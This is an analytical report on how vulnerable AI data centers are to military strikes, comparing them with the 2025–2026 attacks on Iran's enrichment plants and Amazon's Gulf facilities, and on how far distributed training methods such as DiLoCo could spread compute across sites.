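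A data center that generates its own power doesn't depend on a distant grid. *AI Data Centers Need Pioneers to Deliver Scalable Power via Offgrid AI*, a 2025 paper, estimates that an off-grid AI site with 500 MW of reliable power would cost $25 billion to $30 billion to build and equip. That is $50 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt, at the top of the range for sites in general. Marks notes in *What the Iran War Means for Gulf AI Ambitions* that backup generators may keep a data center running for hours but can't replace the grid for long. Generating power on site also adds a valuable, conspicuous plant to the area the owner has to defend.

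Air defense could protect the whole site. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy at the US National Security Council under President Biden, suggested after the Gulf strikes that companies investing heavily in the region might need "missile defense on data centers", according to Fortune's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026). Marks argues that data centers are no more vulnerable to ballistic missiles than oil refineries or desalination plants, which Gulf states have long defended. For Marks, the question is whether governments include data centers in those defenses or treat them as commercial property.

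Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026) quotes an expert asking who would insure a $20 billion facility that a $5,000 drone could disable. The facility's price is also a reason to defend it, since $200 million of air defense would add only 1%. Such a system might stop most drones, but Hendrycks and colleagues consider a more capable attacker with hypersonic missiles. Partial hardening can therefore protect a cluster from a militia or a regional power with cheap drones but still leave it exposed to the United States or China.

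### Whether a determined state could pay

A government that believed its survival depended on AI might accept all these drawbacks. America's largest technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, roughly 2% of the country's GDP, according to Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. An extra $72 billion to bury a 6 GW cluster is affordable by comparison. The state could keep training AI at its surface sites while it dug, then move the chips later. Governments have buried military computers before. The United States has run a command center inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado since 1967, though it uses far less than a gigawatt of power.

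Hendrycks and colleagues reply that rivals could sabotage the project during its long construction, or threaten other things its owner values before it is finished. Rivals would very probably notice the construction. At Lefdal's density, a 1 GW cluster would need about 600,000 square meters of halls. If the halls were five meters high, workers would have to remove three million cubic meters of rock, or around 200,000 truckloads. Denser racks might reduce that volume several-fold, but the excavated rock would still be easy to see from above.

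The US government and analysts noticed Iran's much smaller excavations. In December 2002 the State Department said that images of Natanz showed large underground structures, some already covered with earth, and that Iran clearly meant to "harden and bury" the plant (Carnegie Endowment, 2003). Analysts have followed Pickaxe Mountain since work began there. In November 2026 they also identified a new tunnel site near Behjatabad, halfway between Pickaxe Mountain and Isfahan, less than a year after visible construction started (Cook, 2026, *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat*). The site already had at least four active tunnel entrances. One analyst thought it might be a missile base, and the Institute for Science and International Security could not rule out a nuclear purpose.

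But an attacker may see a tunnel being built and still not stop it. By late November 2026, the United States and Israel had fought two wars against Iran since work began at Pickaxe Mountain, but neither country was known to have bombed the site. Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso suggest in *Update on Iran's Mountain Facilities South of the Natanz Enrichment Plant* that they may have spared it in June 2025 because it was not yet operating. An attacker has little to gain from hitting an empty tunnel, but once the equipment is inside, the rock protects it. Waiting can also give an attacker time to develop better weapons. The Jerusalem Post reports that the US military is developing a new bunker-busting bomb for Pickaxe Mountain.

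A rival that saw a state burying an AI cluster would face the same choice with more at stake. It could attack early, when it would destroy mostly concrete and might start a war with a nuclear power, or wait until the chips arrived. The years of construction would be the most dangerous part of the plan for the state building the site, because the tunnels would reveal its intentions while all its working chips were still above ground.

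## What strikes on both kinds of site have done

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025 and attacked some of its nuclear sites again in 2026. In March 2026, Iran hit Amazon data centers in the Gulf. These attacks are the best public evidence of what a strike does to each kind of site and how long the effects last. The evidence for AI data centers is less direct, because nobody has shown that any of the damaged data centers held a frontier training cluster.

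### Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025

Israel attacked Iran from June 13, 2025 until a ceasefire on June 24. On June 22 the United States struck Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan, where Iran processes and stores uranium. The IAEA lists seven affected facilities that had held nuclear material. Three were enrichment plants, one at Fordow and two at Natanz. The other four, at Isfahan, converted uranium from one chemical form to another or made reactor fuel. The attacks also affected an unfinished research reactor at Khondab. Thirteen of Iran's 22 declared facilities were not damaged, including the nuclear power plant at Bushehr.

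On the first day, Israel destroyed the smaller, above-ground plant at Natanz, where Iran had been enriching uranium to 60%. Within a few days the IAEA saw signs in satellite images that the attack had also hit the larger plant's underground halls. Grossi expected very significant damage at Fordow, because centrifuges are extremely sensitive to vibration, but said nobody could yet assess the damage underground.

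No inspector has been inside any of the three plants since the strikes. The IAEA (2025) stopped its inspections when the attacks began, and its updates during the war relied on commercial satellite images. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear*, writes that the strikes "destroyed or badly damaged" all three. An underground hall that was badly damaged but not destroyed could still hold hundreds of usable centrifuges.

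Officials disagreed about how far the strikes had set Iran back. A first assessment by the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which leaked within days, put the delay at a few months. John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, said Iran would need years to rebuild. Grossi thought Iran could have a few cascades running again within months. In early July the Pentagon estimated the delay at one to two years, while Israel's Atomic Energy Commission put it at many years.

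These estimates partly measure different things. Grossi was talking about a few cascades and Ratcliffe about entire plants. The Israeli commission was talking about Iran's ability to make a nuclear weapon, and added that the delay could last indefinitely if Iran did not get access to nuclear material.

A few surviving cascades could be enough to produce weapons-grade uranium, because Iran had already done most of the enrichment. Raising all 440.9 kilograms of its 60% uranium to 90% would take about 560 SWU by the formula for separative work, if the tails still contained 20% uranium-235. Before the war, Iran's working centrifuges could do about 43,800 SWU a year. If an attack destroyed 98% of them, the rest could still do the remaining enrichment in under a year, provided that Iran could get at the uranium and had somewhere to run the machines. Iran would then have to turn the uranium into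 metal and build a weapon, and the strikes had also damaged its conversion plant.

Iran does not seem to have restarted enrichment before the next war. By November 2025, Iranian officials were saying that the damage at Natanz and Fordow had stopped enrichment, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. In February 2026 the IAEA observed activity at both sites but could not determine its purpose, PBS reported. If the officials were telling the truth, production stopped for at least eight months. Grossi may still have been right, because he was describing what Iran could do. Iran may have been able to enrich but chosen to wait, since restarting a known plant might have provoked more bombing.

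### The uranium that inspectors cannot account for

The strikes probably stopped Iran from enriching more uranium but probably did not destroy what it had already enriched. The IAEA estimates that on June 13, 2025 Iran held 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium, most of it enriched to 5% or less. Inspectors had checked 432.9 of the 440.9 kilograms enriched to up to 60%, and the agency estimated the rest from the plants' operating records.

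The IAEA's guidelines call for inspectors to verify highly enriched uranium every month, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). By November 2026, inspectors had been unable to do this in Iran for 17 months. The missing uranium, enriched to 60%, contains up to 265 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten times the amount whose loss the IAEA normally aims to detect.

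Much of Iran's enriched uranium may still be where Iran put it. In November 2025 the IAEA assessed that nobody had moved the stocks from their sites, the Institute for Science and International Security reported. In March 2026 Grossi said the agency believed a significant amount of the 60% material was in tunnels at Isfahan, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). But a month earlier the agency had told Iran that satellite images showed vehicles regularly moving around the tunnel entrance. A few hundred kilograms of uranium would fit in a truck, so pictures of traffic can't show whether someone has taken it.

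Isfahan may also contain an enrichment plant that no inspector has seen. Iran declared it to the IAEA on June 12, 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but Israel attacked that day. Iran said in February 2026 that the plant had also been attacked, but did not say whether it had held any uranium. Some diplomats believe it is in the tunnels, but a senior diplomat told Reuters that its location and condition were still unknown. Israel and the United States fought a war over Iran's enrichment program without public confirmation of where all the plants were, though their intelligence agencies may know more than the IAEA.

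The attacks also reduced what inspectors could learn afterward. Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA on July 2, 2025. In September it agreed in Cairo on a procedure for new inspections, but it ended the agreement on November 20, when the agency's board passed a resolution demanding information about the uranium. Iran held indirect talks with the United States in Geneva on February 17 and 26, 2026. The United States and Israel attacked again two days after the second round.

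Hendrycks and Khoja hope that a credible threat of sabotage would persuade states to accept inspections of their AI projects. Iran's behavior only partly supports this. Iran negotiated after the bombing, but it never let inspectors back into the bombed plants, and it now cites the threat of more attacks as its reason. It has also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear program, and has pressed the IAEA to keep what it learns confidential.

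### Enrichment sites in the 2026 war

The war that began on February 28, 2026 seems to have done much less new damage to enrichment plants. On March 3 the IAEA saw in satellite images that the entrance buildings of the larger Natanz plant were damaged. Iran reported further attacks on the site on March 12 and 21, and images showed damage to more buildings, none connected with nuclear work. The agency's June 2026 report describes no new damage at Fordow.

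Elsewhere, an attack in late March severely damaged a plant at Khondab that made heavy water, which some reactors need. Iran also reported four attacks on the site of the Bushehr power plant, where images showed one damaged structure. The attackers aimed mainly at other targets. According to the Associated Press, they struck Revolutionary Guard command posts, air defenses, missile and drone launch sites, and airfields, and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

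In November 2026, nearly a year and a half after the first strikes, the IAEA still could not determine how much enriched uranium Iran had, where it was, or whether Iran was enriching more. Its only inspections in the previous quarter were at Bushehr. The agency also does not know how many centrifuges Iran has, because in February 2021, before the strikes, it lost access to the workshops that make and assemble them. Nobody outside Iran can therefore calculate how many are left by subtracting the number destroyed from a known total.

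The strikes seem to have stopped production at the known plants for well over a year, longer than the most pessimistic early estimates. But the second war makes it impossible to know how long the first strikes alone would have stopped production. A delay this long may require an attacker willing to strike again.

### Amazon's data centers in the Gulf

Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), rents computers and storage to other organizations. It groups its data centers into regions and divides each region into "availability zones" with separate power, cooling and networks. If one zone fails, customers who have prepared can keep running their systems in another. AWS opened its Bahrain region in 2019 and its region in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) in 2022.

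On March 1, 2026, drones hit two Amazon facilities in the UAE, and a strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon at first told customers only about connectivity and power problems. Late on March 2, American time, it confirmed that drone strikes were responsible. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), a copy of Amazon's status posts, lists structural damage, loss of power and, in some cases, water damage from fighting the fires.

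Sources differ on what happened in Bahrain. Amazon described "a drone strike in close proximity" to its facility, and Fortune (2026) reported that a drone had landed nearby. Other accounts attribute the damage to debris. The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services* quotes Amazon's description but also mentions fires that started when debris struck the sites. Both could be true, since a drone that explodes near a building throws debris at it. But if the debris came from a drone that defenders had shot down, it could have fallen on the building by chance, and the damage wouldn't show that Iran was aiming there. According to Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed the strikes and said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military. The claim suggests a deliberate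 attack on the company, but doesn't settle whether the drone in Bahrain was meant for that building.

The damage disrupted about 60 AWS services, including rented servers, file storage, databases and the web page customers use to manage their accounts. It badly impaired two of the three zones in the UAE. The third kept running, but some of its services had trouble because they depended on the other two.

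Amazon's public forecasts grew longer as its staff learned more. The first two in the table are for Bahrain alone.

| Date in 2026 | Amazon's forecast for recovery |
|---|---|
| March 2, 09:03 UTC | Many hours |
| March 2, 14:23 UTC | At least a day |
| March 3 | "Prolonged" |
| April 30 | Several months |
| September 15 | Some data lost for good, with the next update on Bahrain due in early 2027 |

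Service in Bahrain worsened after the first strike. Reuters reported a second disruption there in March, according to w.media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war* (2026). Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*, writes that the loss of a second zone in April took the whole region offline. The March disruption and the April loss may have been separate events. Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026) reported that by the end of April neither region could support customers' applications and Amazon had stopped billing for both. Pingoru lists the Bahrain incident as resolved on April 21, but Amazon's later posts contradict this.

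On September 15, after more than six months of trying, Amazon gave up on restoring data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the three UAE zones. It was still working on the other two UAE zones and replacing damaged equipment. The damage in Bahrain had spread across several zones and exceeded what the company had designed its services to withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026). Separate zones protect customers well against a fire or a broken transformer, which rarely affects two zones at once, but an enemy can attack two on the same day.

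Most customers avoided permanent losses by moving their applications to regions outside the Gulf, as Amazon urged, and many did so quickly. Those who had not copied their data in time could not move. MongoDB, which runs databases on AWS, warned customers on its status page *Impaired Cluster Operations* that their databases in Bahrain were not working and that they could neither move them nor restore them from backups there.

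The same problem could affect an AI developer. Finished weights are easy to copy, but a training run also produces intermediate versions of the model, which developers use to resume after a fault. If the only recent copies of these were at the site that was hit, the developer would lose weeks or months of computing as well as the chips. Developers can easily prevent this, since the files are small enough to send elsewhere every day.

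The length of Amazon's outage is a less reliable guide to how long a frontier cluster would be down. Amazon was making repairs in a war zone, had to put its staff's safety first, and had less reason to hurry once most of its customers had moved. The war was probably a greater obstacle than the cost, since Amazon planned to spend $220 billion on infrastructure in 2026 and could easily pay for new buildings in the Gulf. An owner in a safer place, with thousands of idle chips and a rival catching up, might repair a damaged building much faster, although a gigawatt site has far more equipment to replace.

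The public record also doesn't show how many of Amazon's servers the attacks destroyed. On March 3 the company said it would send further updates directly to affected customers, and it has published little detail since. An outage can last for months even if most of the computers survive, because they can't run until the building has power and cooling again. Whether the chips survive would matter to a rival trying to slow down an AI project, since the owner could move surviving chips to another building.

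### Other data centers and the threat to Stargate

On March 11, 2026, a strike hit a data center in Tehran that belonged to Bank Sepah, an Iranian state bank. An Oracle site in Dubai was also damaged later in the war. Much less is publicly known about these two incidents than about Amazon's, including how much equipment was lost and how long repairs took. Oracle supplies OpenAI with computing from the Stargate site at Abilene, but no public evidence shows that the Dubai site did similar work.

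Data centers that hold bank records, run online shops or train AI can look alike from the outside. So far the attackers seem to have chosen them because of who owned or used them, and there is no sign that they wanted to slow anyone's AI research. The Revolutionary Guard said it targeted Amazon because the company supported the US military. Vogt and Kollars' expectation that AI campuses will become wartime targets is therefore more plausible after 2026, but the attacks are little evidence of whether a state would bomb one to win an AI race.

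In April 2026 Iran directly threatened Stargate, OpenAI's AI infrastructure project, which includes a campus in Abu Dhabi, in the UAE. OpenAI and its partners announced the campus in 2025 and planned to build a 1 GW cluster there, about as large as New Carlisle or Abilene. A cluster that size would put frontier compute a few hundred kilometers from the coast of Iran, which had already hit American data centers in the UAE. Most of the largest AI sites are far from any hostile state.

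### Reach, air defense and retaliation

Every site in both records was within range of an enemy already at war or ready to start one, and none was inside a nuclear-armed great power. A rival considering a strike on a frontier cluster in the United States or China would be in a different position.

Israel's attack in June 2025 shows that a government may start a war mainly to stop a technology it fears. In this respect, the attack is closer to the policy that Hendrycks and colleagues describe than anything that has happened to a data center. Israel and the United States had threatened and sabotaged Iran's program for years, but Iran kept enriching uranium. It may have gone no higher than 60% partly because of the threats. But the two countries eventually had to carry out those threats, and eight months later they went to war with Iran again.

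Nobody has bombed North Korea's enrichment plant, although foreign analysts have known its location since 2010. By then North Korea had tested two nuclear weapons. It also had enough artillery near the border to do terrible damage to Seoul, so nuclear weapons may not be the only reason the plant was spared. Either way, the threat of retaliation protected the plant, which was neither secret nor buried under thick rock.

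In 1963 and 1964, before China had the bomb, American officials considered destroying its nuclear facilities, which included a gaseous diffusion plant at Lanzhou. President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack because they feared a wider war and a State Department study had concluded that even a successful strike would delay the program by only a few years. China tested its first weapon in October 1964, using uranium from the Lanzhou plant. The arguments over bombing AI sites today are very similar, except that both likely rivals now have nuclear weapons.

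Nuclear weapons do not always deter attacks on a country's territory. Ukraine has struck air bases and oil refineries deep inside Russia, and Iran has fired missiles at Israel, which is widely believed to have nuclear weapons. Neither Russia nor Israel responded with a nuclear strike. But Ukraine was already fighting off a Russian invasion, and Israel was already bombing Iran, so Ukraine and Iran had less to lose than a state at peace. A rival that bombed an American data center in peacetime would be starting a war with a nuclear power, and would have to believe that losing the AI race was worse than that war.

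If the United States and China were already fighting over something else, such as Taiwan, a data center that supported either side's armed forces might become a target with little further debate. Each government would still worry about escalation, but it would already have decided to go to war. The attacks on Amazon are most informative about this situation.

China would find it much harder to hit a data center in Abilene, Texas, with conventional weapons than Iran did to hit those in the Gulf, because Abilene is about 11,000 kilometers from Beijing. Dubai and Bahrain are close enough to Iran for relatively cheap drones to reach them. The Pentagon has reported that China may be exploring intercontinental missiles with conventional warheads, but American commanders who saw one coming could not be sure that it wasn't nuclear. American forces in East Asia and at sea are much closer to China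 than any large Chinese force is to Texas, so the United States could threaten Chinese data centers with conventional weapons more easily than China could threaten American ones.

This is a problem for MAIM because if China is behind in AI, as Wildeford and Delaney believed in 2025, it has the stronger motive to sabotage its rival but the weaker conventional reach. Defenders of MAIM can reasonably reply that open missile strikes are only the upper part of their escalation ladder and that China has other options lower down, but this reply makes the Iranian bombing campaign a poorer precedent.

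Air defenses differ too. Israel had weakened Iran's before and during the June 2025 war, and Israeli aircraft could operate over much of the country by the time American bombers arrived. Neither the United States nor China would be so open to enemy aircraft at the start of a conflict. The UAE had modern American-made missile defenses in March 2026, and drones still hit two of Amazon's buildings. But those defenses also had to protect military bases, cities, airports and oil facilities, so a government that made protecting a data center a priority might still be able to do it. The US mainland has a small force of long-range interceptors meant to stop a limited missile attack. The country relies mainly on the threat of retaliation to deter an attack by China or Russia.

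Sabotage that no one admits to could avoid some of these dangers. Stuxnet, a computer worm that the United States and Israel are widely believed to have created, wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz around 2009 and 2010 without an explosion or an open war. Iran replaced the broken machines, and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing.

A country can retaliate without striking the attacker's own territory. Iran could not reach data centers in the United States, but it could reach American companies' buildings in the Gulf. The UAE and Bahrain have no nuclear weapons and depend heavily on American protection. An enemy might also doubt that Washington would respond to an attack on a company's servers in Abu Dhabi as it would to an attack on Texas. Companies that move frontier compute to the Gulf would therefore get land, money and electricity, but give up much of the protection that distance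 and the threat of American retaliation provide at home.

The danger grows with the share of a developer's chips that are abroad. If a company trains its best models in the United States and uses a Gulf site to answer customers' questions, an attack on that site would cost it money and slow its service. If the Gulf site held a large part of its training capacity, a hostile state could delay its research without striking the American mainland. Iran's threat to Stargate endangered OpenAI's research only to the extent that OpenAI came to depend on the Abu Dhabi campus for training.

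## Whether the work can be spread over many sites

The more sites a program can spread its work over, the less it loses when an enemy destroys one, even if the attacker can see every site and none is underground. Enrichment can be divided this way with little loss. AI training is harder to divide, but AI companies have made rapid progress, mostly because they struggle to get enough electricity in one place.

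### Why enrichment divides easily

Enrichment can be spread over many sites because each cascade can run independently. Fordow had room for 16 cascades of fewer than 200 centrifuges each, and any of them could have run just as well in its own building. Separative work adds up across machines, so ten cascades at ten sites do as much as ten in one hall. At 2.6 SWU a year per machine, Iran's average in early 2025, ten cascades of 190 machines would do about 4,900 SWU a year, roughly what Holdren allows for one implosion weapon. At Fordow's density, each cascade would take up less floor space than a tennis court.

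The sites also don't need to exchange anything while the centrifuges are running. Operators can enrich uranium to about 4.5% at one site, then truck it to another to finish enriching it. One weapon takes about 5.6 tonnes of natural uranium if the tails hold 0.3% uranium-235. As hexafluoride, that fits in a single standard transport cylinder. After the first step, only about 600 kilograms of uranium would have to move between the two sites.

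Dispersal still has drawbacks. To move the gas between sites, workers have to freeze it in a container, disconnect the container, and heat it again at the other end. Every site needs its own pumps, power supplies and technicians who can keep the rotors from crashing. More sites also mean more people who could reveal the work and more truck traffic that someone could notice. The plants that make the gas and those that later turn it into metal remain potential bottlenecks however many enrichment sites there are.

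Iran did little to disperse its enrichment plants. In November 2009 its government announced plans for ten more, but the only new one it has declared since is at Isfahan. Iran may have lacked parts and skilled people, or preferred a few deep sites to many shallow ones.

### What ties training to one place

Training repeatedly adjusts the same set of weights. In the simplest way of dividing the work, called data parallelism, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and processes different data. Each group then calculates a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change to each weight that would reduce the errors on its data. The groups average their gradients and all make the same update before starting the next step. *A Link Budget for Learning* (Reddy, 2026) gives this constant exchange of gradients as the reason developers normally train large models in one data center.

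Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works through an example based on DeepSeek's V3, a model with 671 billion weights that took about 235,000 steps to train. The time for one exchange is:

Time = 2 × number of weights × bits per weight / link speed

The formula has a factor of 2 because each site both sends and receives. At 32 bits per weight, each exchange moves 43 trillion bits. The first row of the table is Epoch AI's case, and the other rows apply the same formula to faster links.

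| Link speed | One exchange | One exchange per step, whole run | One exchange every 500 steps, whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 megabits per second (home upload) | 8 days | 5,300 years | 11 years |
| 10 gigabits per second (business connection) | 72 minutes | 32 years | 23 days |
| 1 terabit per second | 43 seconds | 117 days | 6 hours |
| 400 terabits per second (top capacity of Microsoft's AI network) | 0.1 seconds | 7 hours | 1 minute |

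These times include only communication. Chips can do some calculations while data is in transit, but on a slow link they would spend nearly all their time waiting. The table also shows the two ways to reduce the waiting, which are to buy a much faster link or to send data much less often.

Engineers can also divide a model by splitting single calculations among chips or by giving each group of chips a few of the model's layers, but these methods need even more communication. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta keeps the most demanding exchanges within one zone of a building and uses only data parallelism between buildings.

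The time needed to move data limits training runs even at a single site. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that with present technology, a three-month run of more than 2 × 10^28 calculations would be inefficient because moving data would take longer than the calculations. That is about 40 times as much computing as xAI used to train Grok 4, one of the largest models of 2025.

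Conventional training is also easy to interrupt, because every copy of the model has to finish a step before any can start the next. If a developer spreads such a run over ten sites, losing one stops all ten until engineers reconfigure the job. The developer still has nine-tenths of its chips, but the run depends on more sites and cables than it would in one place.

### Fast links between campuses

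Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 chips in one building. For Llama 4, released in 2025, it used more than 100,000 in several buildings that were fairly close together. Li and colleagues report that 11.3% of the data traffic crossed between buildings. For 99% of those messages, the delay was at most 85 microseconds, compared with 40 microseconds inside a building. Meta now wants to train on millions of chips, and its engineers write that power limits are forcing them to use regions that may be more than 200 kilometers apart. They have tested the effect of distance by running data through spools of fiber up to 500 kilometers long.

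Other companies are under the same pressure, according to *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data centers* (Shilov, 2026). The notes page *multicluster training* reports that Google trained its first Gemini models across several sites and that OpenAI has confirmed using more than one cluster for GPT-4.5. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes a dedicated network that joins its Fairwater data centers, and a manager in Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes "a network of sites supporting that one job". Smaller customers can now buy something similar. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a commercial service that makes two data centers 83 kilometers apart work as one.

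Most of these accounts don't say how much of the training run took place at each site. In a clearer test published by Nvidia, the company trained a model with 340 billion weights on 3,072 chips, first in one data center and then split between two about 1,000 kilometers apart. Training across two sites ran at over 96% of the single-site speed. This is strong evidence that distance alone doesn't prevent a run from being split between sites, although Llama 4 was trained on more than 30 times as many chips.

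In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI asks whether the same approach would work at 10 GW. Its hypothetical network uses 4,800 kilometers of fiber to connect 23 data centers in the eastern United States, each near a gas power plant with 300 to 800 MW to spare. The AI model being trained has 72 trillion weights, about 100 times as many as DeepSeek's, and each training step takes about five seconds to calculate.

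Light takes 24 milliseconds to travel through 4,800 kilometers of fiber, and sending the gradients over links of 6,000 terabits per second takes about another 190 milliseconds. Each exchange therefore takes less than a quarter of a second, which would add at most five days to a 100-day training run. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of the buildings.

Even so, Epoch AI expects companies to prefer large campuses as long as they can get the power. A single site is simpler to run, needs fewer permits, and would still work if future training methods needed more communication. In August 2026 OpenAI leased a campus planned for 10 GW (Deutscher 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*). But requests to connect more than 200 MW to the American grid can take over 55 months, and utilities hesitate to build for one very large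 customer that might go bankrupt. Epoch AI thinks companies will spread clusters of more than 10 GW over several sites, each with hundreds of megawatts to a few gigawatts.

Dispersal of this kind would not help conceal the work, since each of the 23 imagined sites would be at least 30 times as large as the 10 MW at which Koopmanschap and Barten think detection is still fairly easy. An attacker would have 23 places to hit instead of one, but the run as described would stop, at least briefly, when any of them failed.

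### Training with fewer exchanges

The other way to spread training is to let each site work alone for longer. Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced the best-known method, DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), in 2023. Each site starts with the same weights and trains on its own data for a fixed number of steps, up to 500 in their tests. It then sends out only the total change in its weights. The system averages the changes from all the sites, updates the shared model with the average, and sends the new weights back.

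If the sites go 500 steps between exchanges, they send one five-hundredth as much data. In the DeepSeek example, the total sending time over a 10-gigabit connection drops from 32 years to 23 days. If the sites also round each number to 4 bits instead of 32, the time drops to about three days.

Copies of a model that train separately can diverge, which can make the final model worse. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight has about the same effect as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. It extrapolates that 10,000 sites would need six times as much computing as a central cluster to produce an equally good model. A state that wanted only enough sites to survive a few strikes would need much less than that, but the 50% more computing needed for eight sites would still cost more than burying a cluster, which at Hall's price adds about a third to the cluster's cost.

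The original method also makes the sites wait for each other. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) explains that if an exchange fails, the copies of the model can drift apart until training becomes unstable. Its variant replaces the full exchange with partial ones that keep the copies close enough for training to stay stable. In Reddy's simulations, a very small model performed only slightly worse when each site missed 2% of the exchanges, but its error rose by 16% when sites missed about a quarter of them in long outages. Results from a model this small are only weak evidence about frontier training.

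Google's latest version, described in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026), removes most of the waiting. It divides the chips into independent groups, each of which trains continuously and exchanges the model in 24 pieces, one per step. A central program combines whatever has arrived and ignores any group that is late or missing. A group that comes back online gets up-to-date weights and rejoins.

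In a simulated cluster of 1.2 million chips, each chip failed about once a year, so something broke every minute. When the chips were split into eight independent groups, the cluster spent 88% of its time on useful work, compared with 58% for a conventional run that could drop failed chips and continue. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), a blog post about the same work, gives 27% for a conventional run that can't drop failed chips. Models trained in independent groups scored about as well as those trained conventionally.

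Google built the system to cope with hardware failures, but it would also help after an attack. If a strike destroyed one of eight equal sites halfway through a 100-day run, the other seven could finish the run about a week late. However, the simulated failures were random and temporary, and nobody has published a test in which a frontier run permanently loses a whole site.

Douillard also reports a real run that trained a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States. It used links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing connections between data centers can provide. If the traffic grew in proportion to the model, one with a trillion weights would need about 170 to 420 gigabits per second. Epoch AI assumes that one channel on an optical fiber carries 800 gigabits per second, and a pair of fibers has 64 channels. A government could rent the capacity such a run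 needs without building anything new, so Scher and Thiergart's example of a secret run across 20 data centers looks technically easier than it did in 2024.

Published runs are still far below that scale. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that link their own clusters from communities that pool computers over the internet. The table covers both, along with Google's DiLoCo run, which falls between them.

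| Run | How far apart | Scale | Compared with the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama 4 | Several buildings | More than 100,000 chips | A large developer's main model |
| Nvidia's test | Two sites, about 1,000 km | 3,072 chips, 340 billion weights | About 3% of Llama 4's chips |
| Google's Decoupled DiLoCo | Four US regions | 12 billion weights | About 1% of a trillion-weight model |
| Largest internet runs by late 2025 | Many contributors | 8 to 40 billion weights, up to 6 × 10^23 calculations | About a thousandth of the computing for xAI's Grok 4 |

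Training runs spread over the internet are growing about 20-fold a year, while frontier training runs have been growing fivefold. If both trends continued, the internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts this will happen, mainly because the organizers would struggle to gather enough chips. The largest active network it found, Templar, had about one three-hundredth of the computing speed of a leading data center. Companies that can afford their own data centers have little reason to train this way.

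A government that expected to be bombed would have a reason to spread training over many sites, and it could supply the chips itself. Methods for training across sites exist and work on models of moderate size. As far as is publicly known, though, nobody has used them to train a frontier model, and a state in an AI race might not want to be the first to try.

### Work that spreads more easily than pretraining

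All of this concerns pretraining, the long run in which a model learns from a huge body of text and other data. Much of the other work AI developers do with their chips is easier to divide among sites, and running a finished model is the easiest. At one byte per weight, DeepSeek's model takes up 671 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of one rack of Nvidia's newest chips. A company can put copies in a thousand places, and the copies don't have to exchange anything. If it loses one site, it can serve fewer users, but the other copies keep working.

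Reinforcement learning is in between, because only part of the work is easy to divide among sites. The model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the more successful kinds of answer more likely. The chips that generate attempts need a fairly recent copy of the weights, which can be two to five training steps old, and they send back only text. In INTELLECT-2, the largest decentralized run of this kind by late 2025, the company Prime Intellect used more than 800 contributors' machines to train a model with 32 billion weights. About 80% of the computing went to generating attempts, the part that is easy to divide, and the rest went to updating the model.

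Sending new weights to remote sites could still slow training. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection needs 27 minutes to deliver the two terabytes of a trillion-weight model. Remote sites would have to work with older weights, compress the updates or get faster links. Prime Intellect went back to a central cluster for its larger INTELLECT-3 run.

AI work seems to be shifting toward tasks that are easier to spread over many sites. Microsoft writes that training has changed from one huge job into a range of jobs, including reinforcement learning and generating synthetic data. Epoch AI expects a future 10 GW cluster to spend much of its time on these two jobs.

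This is a problem for MAIM. In the intelligence recursion that Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter, the researchers would be copies of a finished model, and many of their experiments would be far smaller than a frontier training run. A state could spread the copies and these smaller experiments over many sites without any advance in DiLoCo. It would still need a great many chips in total, and it might need a large cluster whenever the research produced a new model to pretrain.

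### How concentrated compute is now

In early November 2026, Epoch AI was tracking 96 AI data centers with a combined IT power of 15.1 GW. The five largest had 3.9 GW, or 26%. They were New Carlisle, Colossus 2, Abilene, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta and a DayOne site in Nusajaya, Malaysia. The tracked sites have a little under half of the world's AI computing, so if power is a fair guide to computing, the five largest have about 12% of the world total (perhaps 8% to 21%). The largest has about 3%.

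A year earlier, Epoch AI estimated that the largest site had less than 2% of the world's AI computing. These estimates are too imprecise to prove that computing has become more concentrated, but they give no sign that it is spreading out. It is already far more dispersed than Iran's declared enrichment was, which took place at three plants.

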